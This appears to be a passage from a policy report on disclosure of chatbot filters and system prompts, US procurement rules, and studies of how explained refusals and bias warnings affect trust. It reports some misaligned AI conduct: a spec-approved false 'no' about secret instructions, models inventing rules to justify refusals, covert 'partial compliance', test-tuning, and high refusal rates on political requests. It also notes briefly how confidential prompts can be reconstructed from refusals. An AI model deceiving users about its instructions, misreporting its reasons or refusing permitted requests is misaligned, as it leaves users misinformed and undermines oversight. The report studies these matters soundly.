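The prompt for Claude Opus 5 is a good example because it covers a political matter in which Anthropic had a stake. In June 2026, the company suspended access to two of its models for more than two weeks to comply with US export controls. Willison (2026) quotes the resulting instruction for Claude to confirm the suspension if asked and to treat the controls like any other political topic, with a fair account and no personal opinions. Readers can see that this passage doesn't direct Claude to defend the company, though Anthropic could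 easily have written it that way.

Readers cannot see every passage of Claude's instructions. In September 2026, Willison asked Claude about a conversation-ending rule that was missing from the published text. Claude replied that the published core was followed by separate blocks on subjects such as memory, web search and citations. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but Willison also concluded that Anthropic had left out crucial parts. The search instructions could matter a great deal for politics because they may affect which news outlets Claude relies on.

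OpenAI instead promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT and its other consumer products. An instruction like the one xAI gave Grok would break that promise. But outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI keeps it, because they have only unofficial copies of ChatGPT's system prompt.

Asking ChatGPT about its instructions does not replace disclosure by OpenAI. The October 2025 Spec gives the example of a confidential instruction never to use the word "delve". If a user asks about the instruction, the model should first decline to answer. If the user keeps probing and demands a yes or no, the approved answer is a false "no". OpenAI treats lying as a last resort, permits it only for instructions explicitly marked confidential, and expects such cases to be extremely rare. Even so, a "no" from ChatGPT is weak evidence that it has no secret instruction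 about Trump.

### Filter categories and the case for secrecy

OpenAI's moderation classifier for developers labels text with the category of harm it detects. These labels can clear up misunderstandings, as "violence" did for the blocked text about Joe Biden's family. But they apply only to that classifier, so outsiders can't tell from them whether ChatGPT uses the same categories, how sensitive its filters are, or which names it blocks.

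Companies have a serious reason to keep some of this secret, because a detailed description of a filter can help people get around it. OpenAI notes in the Spec that its detailed policies on dangerous information can contain dangerous information themselves. For example, a list of the chemical combinations that ChatGPT must not discuss would help someone trying to make a weapon.

The objection that disclosure helps people evade filters is much weaker for rules on political even-handedness. Knowing that ChatGPT must treat both parties' politicians alike would not help anyone do harm. Secrecy makes more sense for rules against election abuse. If OpenAI revealed how many near-identical campaign messages trigger a block, a propagandist could stop just short of that number. But the company could publish the rule and keep the number secret. OpenAI itself says that the need to protect some policies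 does not mean all of them must be confidential.

Secrecy also protects less than it might seem to. OpenAI warns that a determined person could reconstruct a confidential instruction by guessing it one word at a time and watching for refusals. People who want to evade a filter have a reason to make that effort, but an ordinary user who wonders why ChatGPT refused a poem probably won't. Hiding a political rule may therefore do more to keep it from people with a legitimate interest than from people who want to abuse it.

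### Test results that others can repeat

Of these disclosures, only measured results directly show how a model behaves. Anthropic's are the most useful because outsiders can repeat its test more easily than OpenAI's. They can also use a different model as the judge and check which side got the worse answer in the pairs that failed. Anthropic says it runs the test before each model launch, and in 2026 it reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

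Once a company publishes a test, it can train its model to do well on those exact prompts. An outside tester could guard against this by writing new prompt pairs on the same pattern. Neither Anthropic's scores nor OpenAI's measure how often the company's chatbot refuses real users' requests about each party. That figure would be the most direct evidence on complaints about asymmetric refusals, but the company would have to sort private conversations by politician to calculate it.

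### Notices to users and government requests

A user whose request has just failed would probably prefer a short explanation to a long public document. In the Spec's example of a good explanation, a user asks why ChatGPT won't write erotica, and the model replies that OpenAI's policies currently prohibit sexually explicit content. The user can check this against the published rules. In another example, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and the model tells a user who wanted miles that it can't provide them.

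OpenAI tells the model to avoid hinting at hidden messages that the user may not know about. If a concealed instruction affects an answer, the model should acknowledge the conflict only in broad terms, and should not do even that if the instruction is marked confidential. A user could therefore get a clear explanation of a public rule but almost no explanation of a secret one, where it would be most valuable.

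The Oversight Board recommends that companies give users a clear and specific notice whenever a legal restriction, company policy, formal government request or informal government pressure has caused a refusal or influenced an answer. The notice should name the restriction and the country it comes from. For example, if Gemini refused to criticise Thailand's king for a user in Australia because of Thai law, the notice should tell the user that Thai law was the reason.

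Social media has a precedent for this kind of disclosure. Meta's Oversight Board recommended that the company tell users when it removed a post because of a government request. Meta made the change in 2024 and published evidence that users were receiving the notices.

Chatbot refusals can be harder to explain than removed posts. Meta has a record when it removes a post at a government's request, but when a model refuses because of something it learned in training, the company may not know the cause. The Board's tests also found models inventing rules to explain their refusals. A notice is therefore most trustworthy when it comes from the software that applied a filter, because that software can record which rule it used. For a refusal the model learned, the company might honestly be able to disclose only that the model declined and that no published rule required it to.

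The Board also recommends that AI companies disclose government requests that affect a model's output, whether during training, fine-tuning, pre-release review or later changes, and explain how they responded. It also recommends that companies publish a policy for handling demands that conflict with international human rights law. Meta, Google and X already publish some information about government requests to remove content. If OpenAI published similar records, researchers could compare the dates of requests with sudden changes in refusals, although the records might never include informal pressure.

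### What the law requires

OpenAI published a summary of training data under the European Union's AI Act. It is the main European disclosure relevant to ChatGPT's politics, but outsiders cannot learn from it which requests ChatGPT blocks or why.

The United States has addressed political bias directly, but only in the models that federal agencies buy. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on July 23, 2025, which sets two principles for these models. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be nonpartisan, and developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the models' answers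 unless the user prompts those judgements or they are "otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

This exception seems to reward disclosure, because a partisan instruction might comply with the order if the developer published it but not if the developer hid it. If so, xAI could defend its July 2025 instruction about media bias by pointing out that users were able to read it.

Memo M-26-04, Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), turned the order into contract terms on December 11, 2025. Agencies that want to buy a language model must request at least four things from the seller:

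- an acceptable use policy
- model, system or data cards, which summarise training, risks and test scores
- resources that help users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles

If an agency decides it needs more information, it can ask for details including system prompts, the types of output restricted by "content moderation and safety filters", and the methods and results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. It can also ask resellers about any filters or instructions they added. Agencies therefore don't have to request any of the items that would reveal the most about asymmetric refusals. The memo advises them not to demand sensitive technical data such as a model's weights.

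The memo does not cover national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to them where feasible. It also exempts models under free open-source licences and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for administrative work. It expires after two years unless the Office extends it.

The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) that the memo does not ban any particular model, and that agencies should mark the relevant requirements as material to the contract. A seller that fails to meet them could lose the contract or face liability under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. The penalties could be severe, but a company can meet much of the minimum list with documents it already publishes.

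### What agencies have done since March 2026

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Little public evidence shows how they have applied those policies since. The memo does not require agencies to publish sellers' answers, so a company could fully describe its political filters to the government without the public learning about them.

The best account of the early results is Hickok's (2026) Lawfare article, *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, published two weeks after the deadline. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had warned the government that Grok was neither objective nor neutral. According to Hickok, the administration kept expanding its use of Grok and had not imposed the "pretty harsh" repercussions that a White House official had told Congress to expect.

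Hickok mainly criticizes the government for letting sellers evaluate themselves. An earlier memo on buying AI required independent evaluation, but M-26-04 does not mention it. Companies can tune their models to popular tests, and they have an interest in the results. M-26-04 also sets no minimum level of detail for the cards that sellers submit. Hickok notes that the updated card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias".

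This criticism is convincing, and it applies equally to the bias tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on their own models. An agency could reduce the problem by requesting the test method and repeating the test. The optional list allows this but does not require it.

Hickok also objects that complaints about biased answers will mostly go to the seller, which then decides whether to act. This is a weakness of the feedback mechanism on the minimum list. But the memo separately requires each agency to give its own staff a way to report violations, so the government doesn't have to rely entirely on sellers to learn of them.

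Existing contracts are a larger gap, because agencies have to amend them only "to the extent practicable" and before using an option to extend them. Hickok reports that OpenAI's $1 contract with the government ran until August 2026, and that xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025. An agency could therefore have used Grok for a year after the March deadline without adding the new terms.

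### When the government asks for neutrality

A government that demands neutral answers also gains some power over what counts as neutral. Fortune reported that the executive order names diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as threats to reliable AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. A company that depends on government contracts might respond by shifting its chatbot's answers to the right and calling them more neutral.

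The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* argues that Anthropic is bringing Claude into line with current political demands. It points out that the company's training rewards answers that may include respect for "the importance of traditional values and institutions". TechRadar raised a similar suspicion about OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec, which appeared soon after people who had accused OpenAI of bias came to power. OpenAI denied any political motive.

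Anthropic says it has trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, and OpenAI's first Model Spec, published that May, already included an instruction to assume an objective point of view. Both came before Trump's return to office, which weakens the argument that the companies adopted neutrality because of pressure from his government. Political pressure may still have affected how they later interpreted neutrality, or how eagerly they publicised it. OpenAI publishes dated versions of the Spec, so critics can at least look for rules that changed after the government made a demand.

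The procurement memo's optional list includes any changes a company made to comply with the regulations of a government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". An agency can therefore ask whether China or the European Union has influenced a model, but the list has no equivalent item for the U.S. government. The Oversight Board's recommendations would cover influence from every government, including informal pressure from the one buying the model.

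Hickok recommends independent evaluation as a check on sellers, but the evaluators would also have to be independent of the White House. If federal officials graded a model's answers, they could fail it for discussing systemic racism fairly, and the seller would have a financial reason to stop it from doing so. Public tests would make this harder to hide, because anyone could read the answers officials had failed.

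## Whether explanations and disclosure raise trust

The title of the White House's memo on buying AI begins with "Increasing Public Trust", and some chatbot users also expect openness to increase trust. One person interviewed for *AI Ethics and Social Norms* (2025) suggested that if chatbots were more open about their data and sources, "it could significantly improve user trust". But such interviews only show how people expect to react, and the experimental results are less encouraging. Those results are also easy to misread, because trust, trustworthiness and reliance are different things.

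Trust is a user's readiness to believe what ChatGPT writes. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) treats trust as the opposite of monitoring, so someone who trusts an answer feels little need to check it. ChatGPT is trustworthy if its answers are accurate and fair enough to justify that belief. Reliance is acting on its answers, such as by repeating them to a friend or using them to choose a candidate.

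People can keep relying on a chatbot after it has misled them. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States who had received misleading answers, most often oversimplified or outdated. Afterwards, 54% kept using ChatGPT, 39% used it less and 7% stopped.

Honest disclosure can succeed even if it lowers trust. Suppose ChatGPT treats both parties alike in 70% of political requests, but one user believes the figure is 90% and another believes it is 50%. If OpenAI published a convincing measurement, both would move to 70%. The first would trust ChatGPT less and the second more, so average trust would stay the same although both users would now be right. If most users had overestimated the figure, as the first did, average trust would rightly fall.

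In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of university students, those who knew little about how language models work trusted ChatGPT more than those with technical knowledge did. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that teaching people about ChatGPT could make them more cautious. Experiments on disclosure should therefore measure whether trust moves closer to what the chatbot deserves, as well as whether it rises, but few existing experiments do both.

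### Explaining a refusal

In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester and colleagues (2024) compared several ways for a chatbot to turn down a request, in one study about technical limits and another about policy restrictions. Participants found a brief denial with no reason more frustrating than the alternatives, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated a reply that diverted them to something else.

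Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested a wider range of replies on 480 people, each of whom rated eight. The requests sounded harmless, but the researchers gave participants either a good or a bad motive for making them. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might be collecting them for a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people. The chatbot's reply took one of five forms:

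- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal that offered related information instead
- partial compliance, which gave general information without the details requested
- a full answer

Participants preferred a full answer regardless of the motive they were assigned, and they rated flat refusals worst. Giving a reason for refusing improved ratings somewhat, especially ratings of how open the chatbot seemed about its decision. Of the four alternatives to a full answer, partial compliance did best. It lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

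Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, and never mentions refusing, so the most popular way of withholding something was also the least candid. A company that trained ChatGPT to maximise satisfaction might teach it to write a weak poem about a politician without mentioning what it had held back. The user would be happier than if ChatGPT had refused and explained why, but would know less about the filter. The study does not show how people would feel if they discovered this later.

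The best predictor of people's ratings was whether the reply matched what they expected, so published rules might also help by telling people what to expect. Someone who already knows that ChatGPT won't write thousands of campaign messages may be less annoyed when it declines. This is a guess, because Zheng and colleagues did not vary what people knew about the rules.

### When explanations stop helping

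Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful and most recent test of explained refusals, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 Americans a chatbot's responses to 18 general questions. Some answers were correct and others were hallucinations (plausible but false). The chatbot refused none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Half of the groups that saw refusals also got a reason, either that the chatbot could not find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

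Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. The average ratings for refusals were as follows.

| Number of refusals | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 out of 18 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 out of 18 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason clearly helped when refusals were infrequent, but with four refusals the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. People may accept an explanation once or twice and then start to see the chatbot as unhelpful. Even at best, the average rating was below 2, so refusals remained unpopular even when explained.

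At the end, participants rated the chatbot as a whole on 13 items, including whether it was trustworthy, believable and reliable. These ratings did not differ detectably between the five groups, but the experiment was a weak test of whether explanations affect trust. A gain of 0.68 points on two replies out of 18 raises a person's average satisfaction by less than 0.08 points, and the study could easily have missed an effect of that size on the overall rating. The researchers also combined the ratings of trust, friendliness and usefulness into a single score because they were so closely correlated.

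Satisfaction was a poor guide to trustworthiness in this study. Participants liked hallucinations better than refusals, even though they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than correct answers. They also did not consider the answers of a chatbot that sometimes refused more accurate than those of one that never did. People with a strong need for definite answers rated the chatbot that never refused about 0.4 points higher overall.

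Nahar and colleagues assigned the reasons to questions as part of the study design, so the reasons did not reflect why a model had declined. People were more satisfied with the refusals anyway. The Oversight Board found that models, too, sometimes give reasons for refusing that they do not follow. A plausible invented reason could please users as much as the true one, so higher satisfaction would not show that disclosure had made anyone better informed.

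The study is a limited guide to political refusals because the researchers skipped questions on politics and religion, and the reasons they used concerned missing or conflicting information. Users have nobody to blame for missing information, but they could blame OpenAI if ChatGPT told them that company policy forbids a poem about their preferred candidate. Giving a policy reason might still be better than giving none, because users could check the rule. Wester and colleagues' study of policy restrictions makes this more plausible, but it concerned how people felt about the refusal, not whether they thought the company was partisan.

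The study's refusal rates may also be unrealistic. In the AI Watchman audit, no system refused more than 3.9% of Wikipedia text, well below the 11% that the study counted as infrequent. A short reason might therefore help someone who makes ordinary requests. But GPT-5.2 refused 23% of the Oversight Board's requests to criticise authorities, close to the rate at which explanations stopped making a clear difference. Reducing refusals may therefore help a user who often asks for political satire more than improving the explanations would.

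### Telling people that ChatGPT is biased

Telling people about a bias is a different kind of disclosure because it concerns the answers they do receive. The closest evidence comes from DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, in which ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 people out of beliefs that most economists reject. Beforehand, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups.

| Group | What participants read first | Loss of persuasion compared with no message |
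|---|---|---|
| No message | A waiting screen | Not applicable |
| Bias without a direction | AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them | None detectable |
| Bias against the reader's party, light version | ChatGPT's training data includes much material from the other side, which may skew its answers | 23% |
| Bias against the reader's party, strong version | The same text, with facts and a photograph linking Sam Altman to the other party | 28% |

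Without a message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.86 points after the strong warning. The share of people who gave up the belief entirely was 34.4% without a message and 22.1% after the strong warning. The strong warning probably reduced persuasion by between 16% and 40%.

The strong warning also lowered people's general trust in AI chatbots, but by much less, a tenth of a standard deviation (d = −0.10). It reduced their willingness to have AI challenge their opinions again (d = −0.20) and how persuasive they found the conversation (d = −0.31) more than it reduced general trust. People seem to have become warier of this kind of conversation without changing their opinion of chatbots very much.

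In the transcripts, participants who saw the strong warning wrote more and argued more, which suggests that they had not simply stopped paying attention. DiGiuseppe and Robison take this as a sign that the warning activated party loyalties, so that people looked for ways to resist a source they saw as belonging to the other side.

The loss of trust was probably not deserved in these conversations, because the researchers had told ChatGPT to argue for the consensus among economists and not to make up evidence. A warning about political bias in general made people less open to answers that were probably accurate, and those who resisted ChatGPT's arguments were more likely to keep a poorly supported belief.

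The warnings also differed from honest disclosure because they told Republicans that ChatGPT's training data leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right. The data contains both left-leaning and right-leaning material, but it cannot lean both ways overall. If OpenAI published its test results, it would have to give everyone the same figures. The experiment is therefore a better guide to how a hostile campaign could damage trust with selected facts than to how a balanced account would affect it.

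The message that mentioned bias without giving its direction is closer to what a company might say about itself. It admitted that bias might remain and called AI systems "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". It made almost no difference to persuasion, with an estimated loss of 0.03 points on the five-step scale. Even allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate, a loss of more than about a sixth of ChatGPT's persuasive effect is unlikely. Most participants could later say correctly whether the text had mentioned a particular bias, so they had not just skipped it. A vague admission like this probably does a company little harm, but it also gives users nothing they can act on.

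### A warning about motives

Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that a different general warning had a large effect in two experiments with 3,208 Americans, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5 in the second. The model was instructed to change their opinion. Some participants first read that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, can follow instructions to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

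The warnings cut the change in people's opinions by about 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. In the second experiment, also telling some people which way the model would argue made no detectable difference. Without a warning, opinions moved by an average of about 8 points on a 100-point scale, though this varied widely between topics.

It is unclear why this general warning worked when DiGiuseppe and Robison's had no detectable effect. One likely reason is that it described a motive. Orchinik and Rand's text raised the possibility that someone had told the model to manipulate the reader, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison's presented bias as a fault that developers were trying to correct. The topics also differed, and people may find it easier to keep an opinion about family values than a mistaken belief about trade deficits once a chatbot has given them good evidence against it.

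If motive is the reason, disclosing who wrote a political filter and why could matter more to users than disclosing that the filter exists. OpenAI would gain little from explaining a fault, such as a classifier mistaking a car accident for violence, if users still suspected a motive, such as an instruction to protect a politician. An outside audit might persuade them better than the company's own account. Neither experiment tested this directly.

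The warnings reduced general trust in generative AI by an estimated 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, with a range from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7, so the change was not statistically significant. This result is close to the small but clear fall in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study. If trust ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, that study's fall of d = −0.10 would equal 2.5 points, just outside the range.

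In one respect, this is the best example of disclosure working as it should. The warning was true, since the model was instructed to persuade, and people became harder to persuade without deciding that AI in general was worthless. But the researchers didn't test whether the same warning would also make people resist a chatbot that gave them accurate and balanced information. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results suggest that a warning can do that, at least if people are also told the chatbot is biased against their party.

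### When the bias is on the user's side

Everyone who read a partisan warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment was told that ChatGPT was biased against them. If OpenAI announced that its models leaned left, it would instead be telling many Democrats that ChatGPT was biased in their favor. *How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?* (Messer, 2025) provides some evidence on how they might react. In three experiments with 513 people, those who thought the AI's text or images matched their own politics accepted and relied on it more. They were more willing to give it access to sensitive functions on their phones and to support its use in decisions such as approving loans. They also tended to see the match as a sign of objectivity.

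Disclosing a left lean might therefore lower trust among Republicans and raise it among Democrats. Average trust could stay almost the same while the gap between the parties widened. The Republicans' reaction would be reasonable, but a Democrat who trusted ChatGPT more after learning that it was biased would be making a mistake. These shifts in trust are only a prediction, because Messer studied perceived alignment and did not test an announcement by a company. People may also react differently to an official admission than to a slant they agree with and barely notice.

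Trust may also depend on whether the chatbot behaves as described. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, chatbots declared a party, and people found the conversations less satisfying when a chatbot took a position they would not expect from that party. People may therefore dislike a chatbot that does not match its label, though this finding does not show that they trust it less. Published rules could cause a similar reaction when a model breaks them, and even GPT-5.4 Thinking failed to follow the Model Spec on about one in eight test prompts. A user who has read that ChatGPT will argue either side of an issue has more reason to be annoyed when it refuses than a user who never saw the rule.

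### Knowing about a bias and resisting it

Disclosure might be worthwhile even if it lowered trust, provided it helped people resist a biased answer. The evidence that it does is mixed. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) found that people who talked with a partisan model moved towards its position, even if they held the opposite view. Those who recognised the bias moved just as much, though people who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected. However, the study did not test explicit warnings, and participants had to notice the bias for themselves. Orchinik and Rand's results suggest that a warning just before the conversation can work much better.

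Labels on sources seem to offer less protection. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, used color-coded citations in both of their experiments with left-leaning and right-leaning fact-checking chatbots. The chatbots marked left-leaning outlets in blue and right-leaning outlets in red. In the first experiment, participants also saw a list of typical outlets before using each chatbot, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for the left-leaning one and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one.

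The 705 participants rated how much they trusted a series of political headlines before and after checking them with the chatbot. Their trust moved towards the chatbot's verdict even when the verdict came from the other political side or was wrong. Political distance had a small effect. When a true headline was far from a participant's own politics, confirmation from an equally distant chatbot raised trust in it less. Political distance did not affect how far trust in false headlines fell.

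Participants who could see a chatbot's political sources still relied on it, including when it misled them. The experiments can't show whether the coloured labels made people more careful, because no group used the same chatbots without them. The labels also revealed only part of the bias, because participants had to infer from the answers what the system prompt had added.

Transparency can even lead people to trust answers they have not checked. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* found that people trusted chatbot answers more when they came with citations. That is sensible if the citations support the answer, but it also means that a company can benefit from appearing open. Participants trusted answers to political questions more than other answers, and the researchers suggest this may be because people asked questions that fitted their existing politics.

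### Transparency in other settings

Research on social media comes closer to testing explanations of real filtering decisions. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed 32 million posts on Reddit, where each forum is moderated separately. Users who were told why a post had broken the rules were less likely to have later posts removed. In another 2019 study, Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 people whose posts had been removed and found that those who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair.

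A judgement of fairness is more relevant to the question about ChatGPT than a rating of satisfaction. But moderators chose which removals to explain and may have chosen the clearer cases, so the explanations may not account for the whole effect. Reddit users also learned how to write a post that would stay up. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a poem about a politician gains less from learning that a rule forbids it. Learning that no rule forbids it would be more useful, because they could then try again or report the refusal as an error.

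Explaining a system in more detail does not always raise trust in it. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) examines an online course in which students graded each other's work and an algorithm adjusted the grades. Students who received a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they also received an explanation of how it worked. This benefit disappeared when the explanation included too much information. Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally no matter how much they learned about it.

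Having a request refused is also disappointing, so the same pattern may apply to ChatGPT. If it does, a sentence naming the relevant rule at the moment of refusal would do more for trust than a link to the whole Model Spec, and people who had never been refused would hardly react to either. The full Spec would still be useful, because journalists and researchers need the detail to check the company, and ordinary users may benefit from those checks without reading it. But the pattern may not hold for political bias, because grades are personal rather than partisan, and someone who suspects such bias might see a short explanation as evasive.

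Disclosure can also damage trust directly. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found across 13 experiments that people who admitted using AI in their work consistently earned less trust than people who did not admit it. A company that expects credit for honesty may likewise find that its audience reacts mainly to what it disclosed. The comparison with ChatGPT is loose, though, because using AI may look like a shortcut when people expected someone's own work, whereas most people probably expect a chatbot to have some limits.

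People may think less of a writer who admits using AI and still accept the argument. *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read public policy messages. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Labelling them as written by AI or by a human expert did not change how persuasive they were, although most people believed the labels.

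Changing a chatbot's answers may earn trust more reliably than describing how a company filters them. Stanford GSB reported that in the 2025 survey, more users trusted a model's answers when it had been told to be neutral. In *A nonpartisan source grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, people who used a chatbot built on nonpartisan sources rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased. It is hard to know how much these ratings were due to the sources and how much to the answers themselves.

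### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have shown people a chatbot's actual filter rules and then measured whether they trusted it more or thought it less politically biased. The claim that disclosure would raise trust in ChatGPT has therefore apparently not been tested directly. The table shows ratings of how well the closest evidence applies to that claim.

| Evidence | What it has in common with disclosing ChatGPT's filters | Most important difference | How far it carries over |
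|---|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT, party politics and a measure of trust | An accusation of bias instead of an account of a filter | Moderately |
| Orchinik and Rand | A true statement about a model, with trust measured before and after | A warning about persuasion | Moderately |
| Wester and colleagues | Refusals based on policy | Reactions to the refusal, not to the company | Moderately for frustration, weakly for trust |
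| Jhaver and colleagues | Real filtering decisions and judgements of fairness | Users' own posts, and no random assignment | Moderately for fairness |
| Kizilcec | An algorithm explained to disappointed users | Course grades | Weakly |
| Zheng and colleagues | Explained refusals compared with vaguer replies | Assigned roles and no rating of trust | Weakly |
| Nahar and colleagues | Explained refusals and an overall rating that includes trust | No politics, and missing information as the reason | Weakly |
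| Messer | Reactions to politically slanted AI | No disclosure by a company | Weakly |
| He and colleagues | Visible political sources | No comparison group without the labels | Weakly |
| Schilke and Reimann | A direct test of disclosure and trust | People admitting that they used AI | Very weakly |

None of these studies has a high grade, and they measure different things, so averaging their results would be misleading. The studies in which explanations did best measured satisfaction or fairness. Those that measured trust in AI after a political warning found a small fall or no clear change. This is unsurprising because the warnings gave people no reason to trust it more. A disclosure that ChatGPT's filters treat both parties alike would give them one, but nobody knows how many would believe it.

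Outside researchers would struggle to run the missing experiment on ChatGPT, because only OpenAI knows all of its filters. They could instead build a chatbot from an openly available model and add their own filter. Half of the participants would use a version that refused to mock politicians from either party, and the other half would use one that refused to mock only one party's politicians. Within each half, some people would see the true rule and the others would see only the refusals. The participants' task could be modelled on *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2026), in which 254 people looked for unfair responses themselves.

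The researchers would then measure trust, perceived bias and reliance separately for Democrats and Republicans. If disclosure works as intended, people who see the rule should trust the even-handed chatbot more and the partisan one less. If they trust both more, disclosure is raising trust regardless of whether the chatbot is partisan. If they trust both less, they are reacting to the mention of a filter rather than to what it does.

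Such an experiment would need about 1,570 people in each of its four groups, or roughly 6,300 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as d = 0.10 with a simple comparison. If it measured trust before as well as after, and the two measurements had a correlation of 0.8, about 565 people per group would be enough, which is only slightly more than DiGiuseppe and Robison had in each of theirs. Comparing Democrats with Republicans would require more people.
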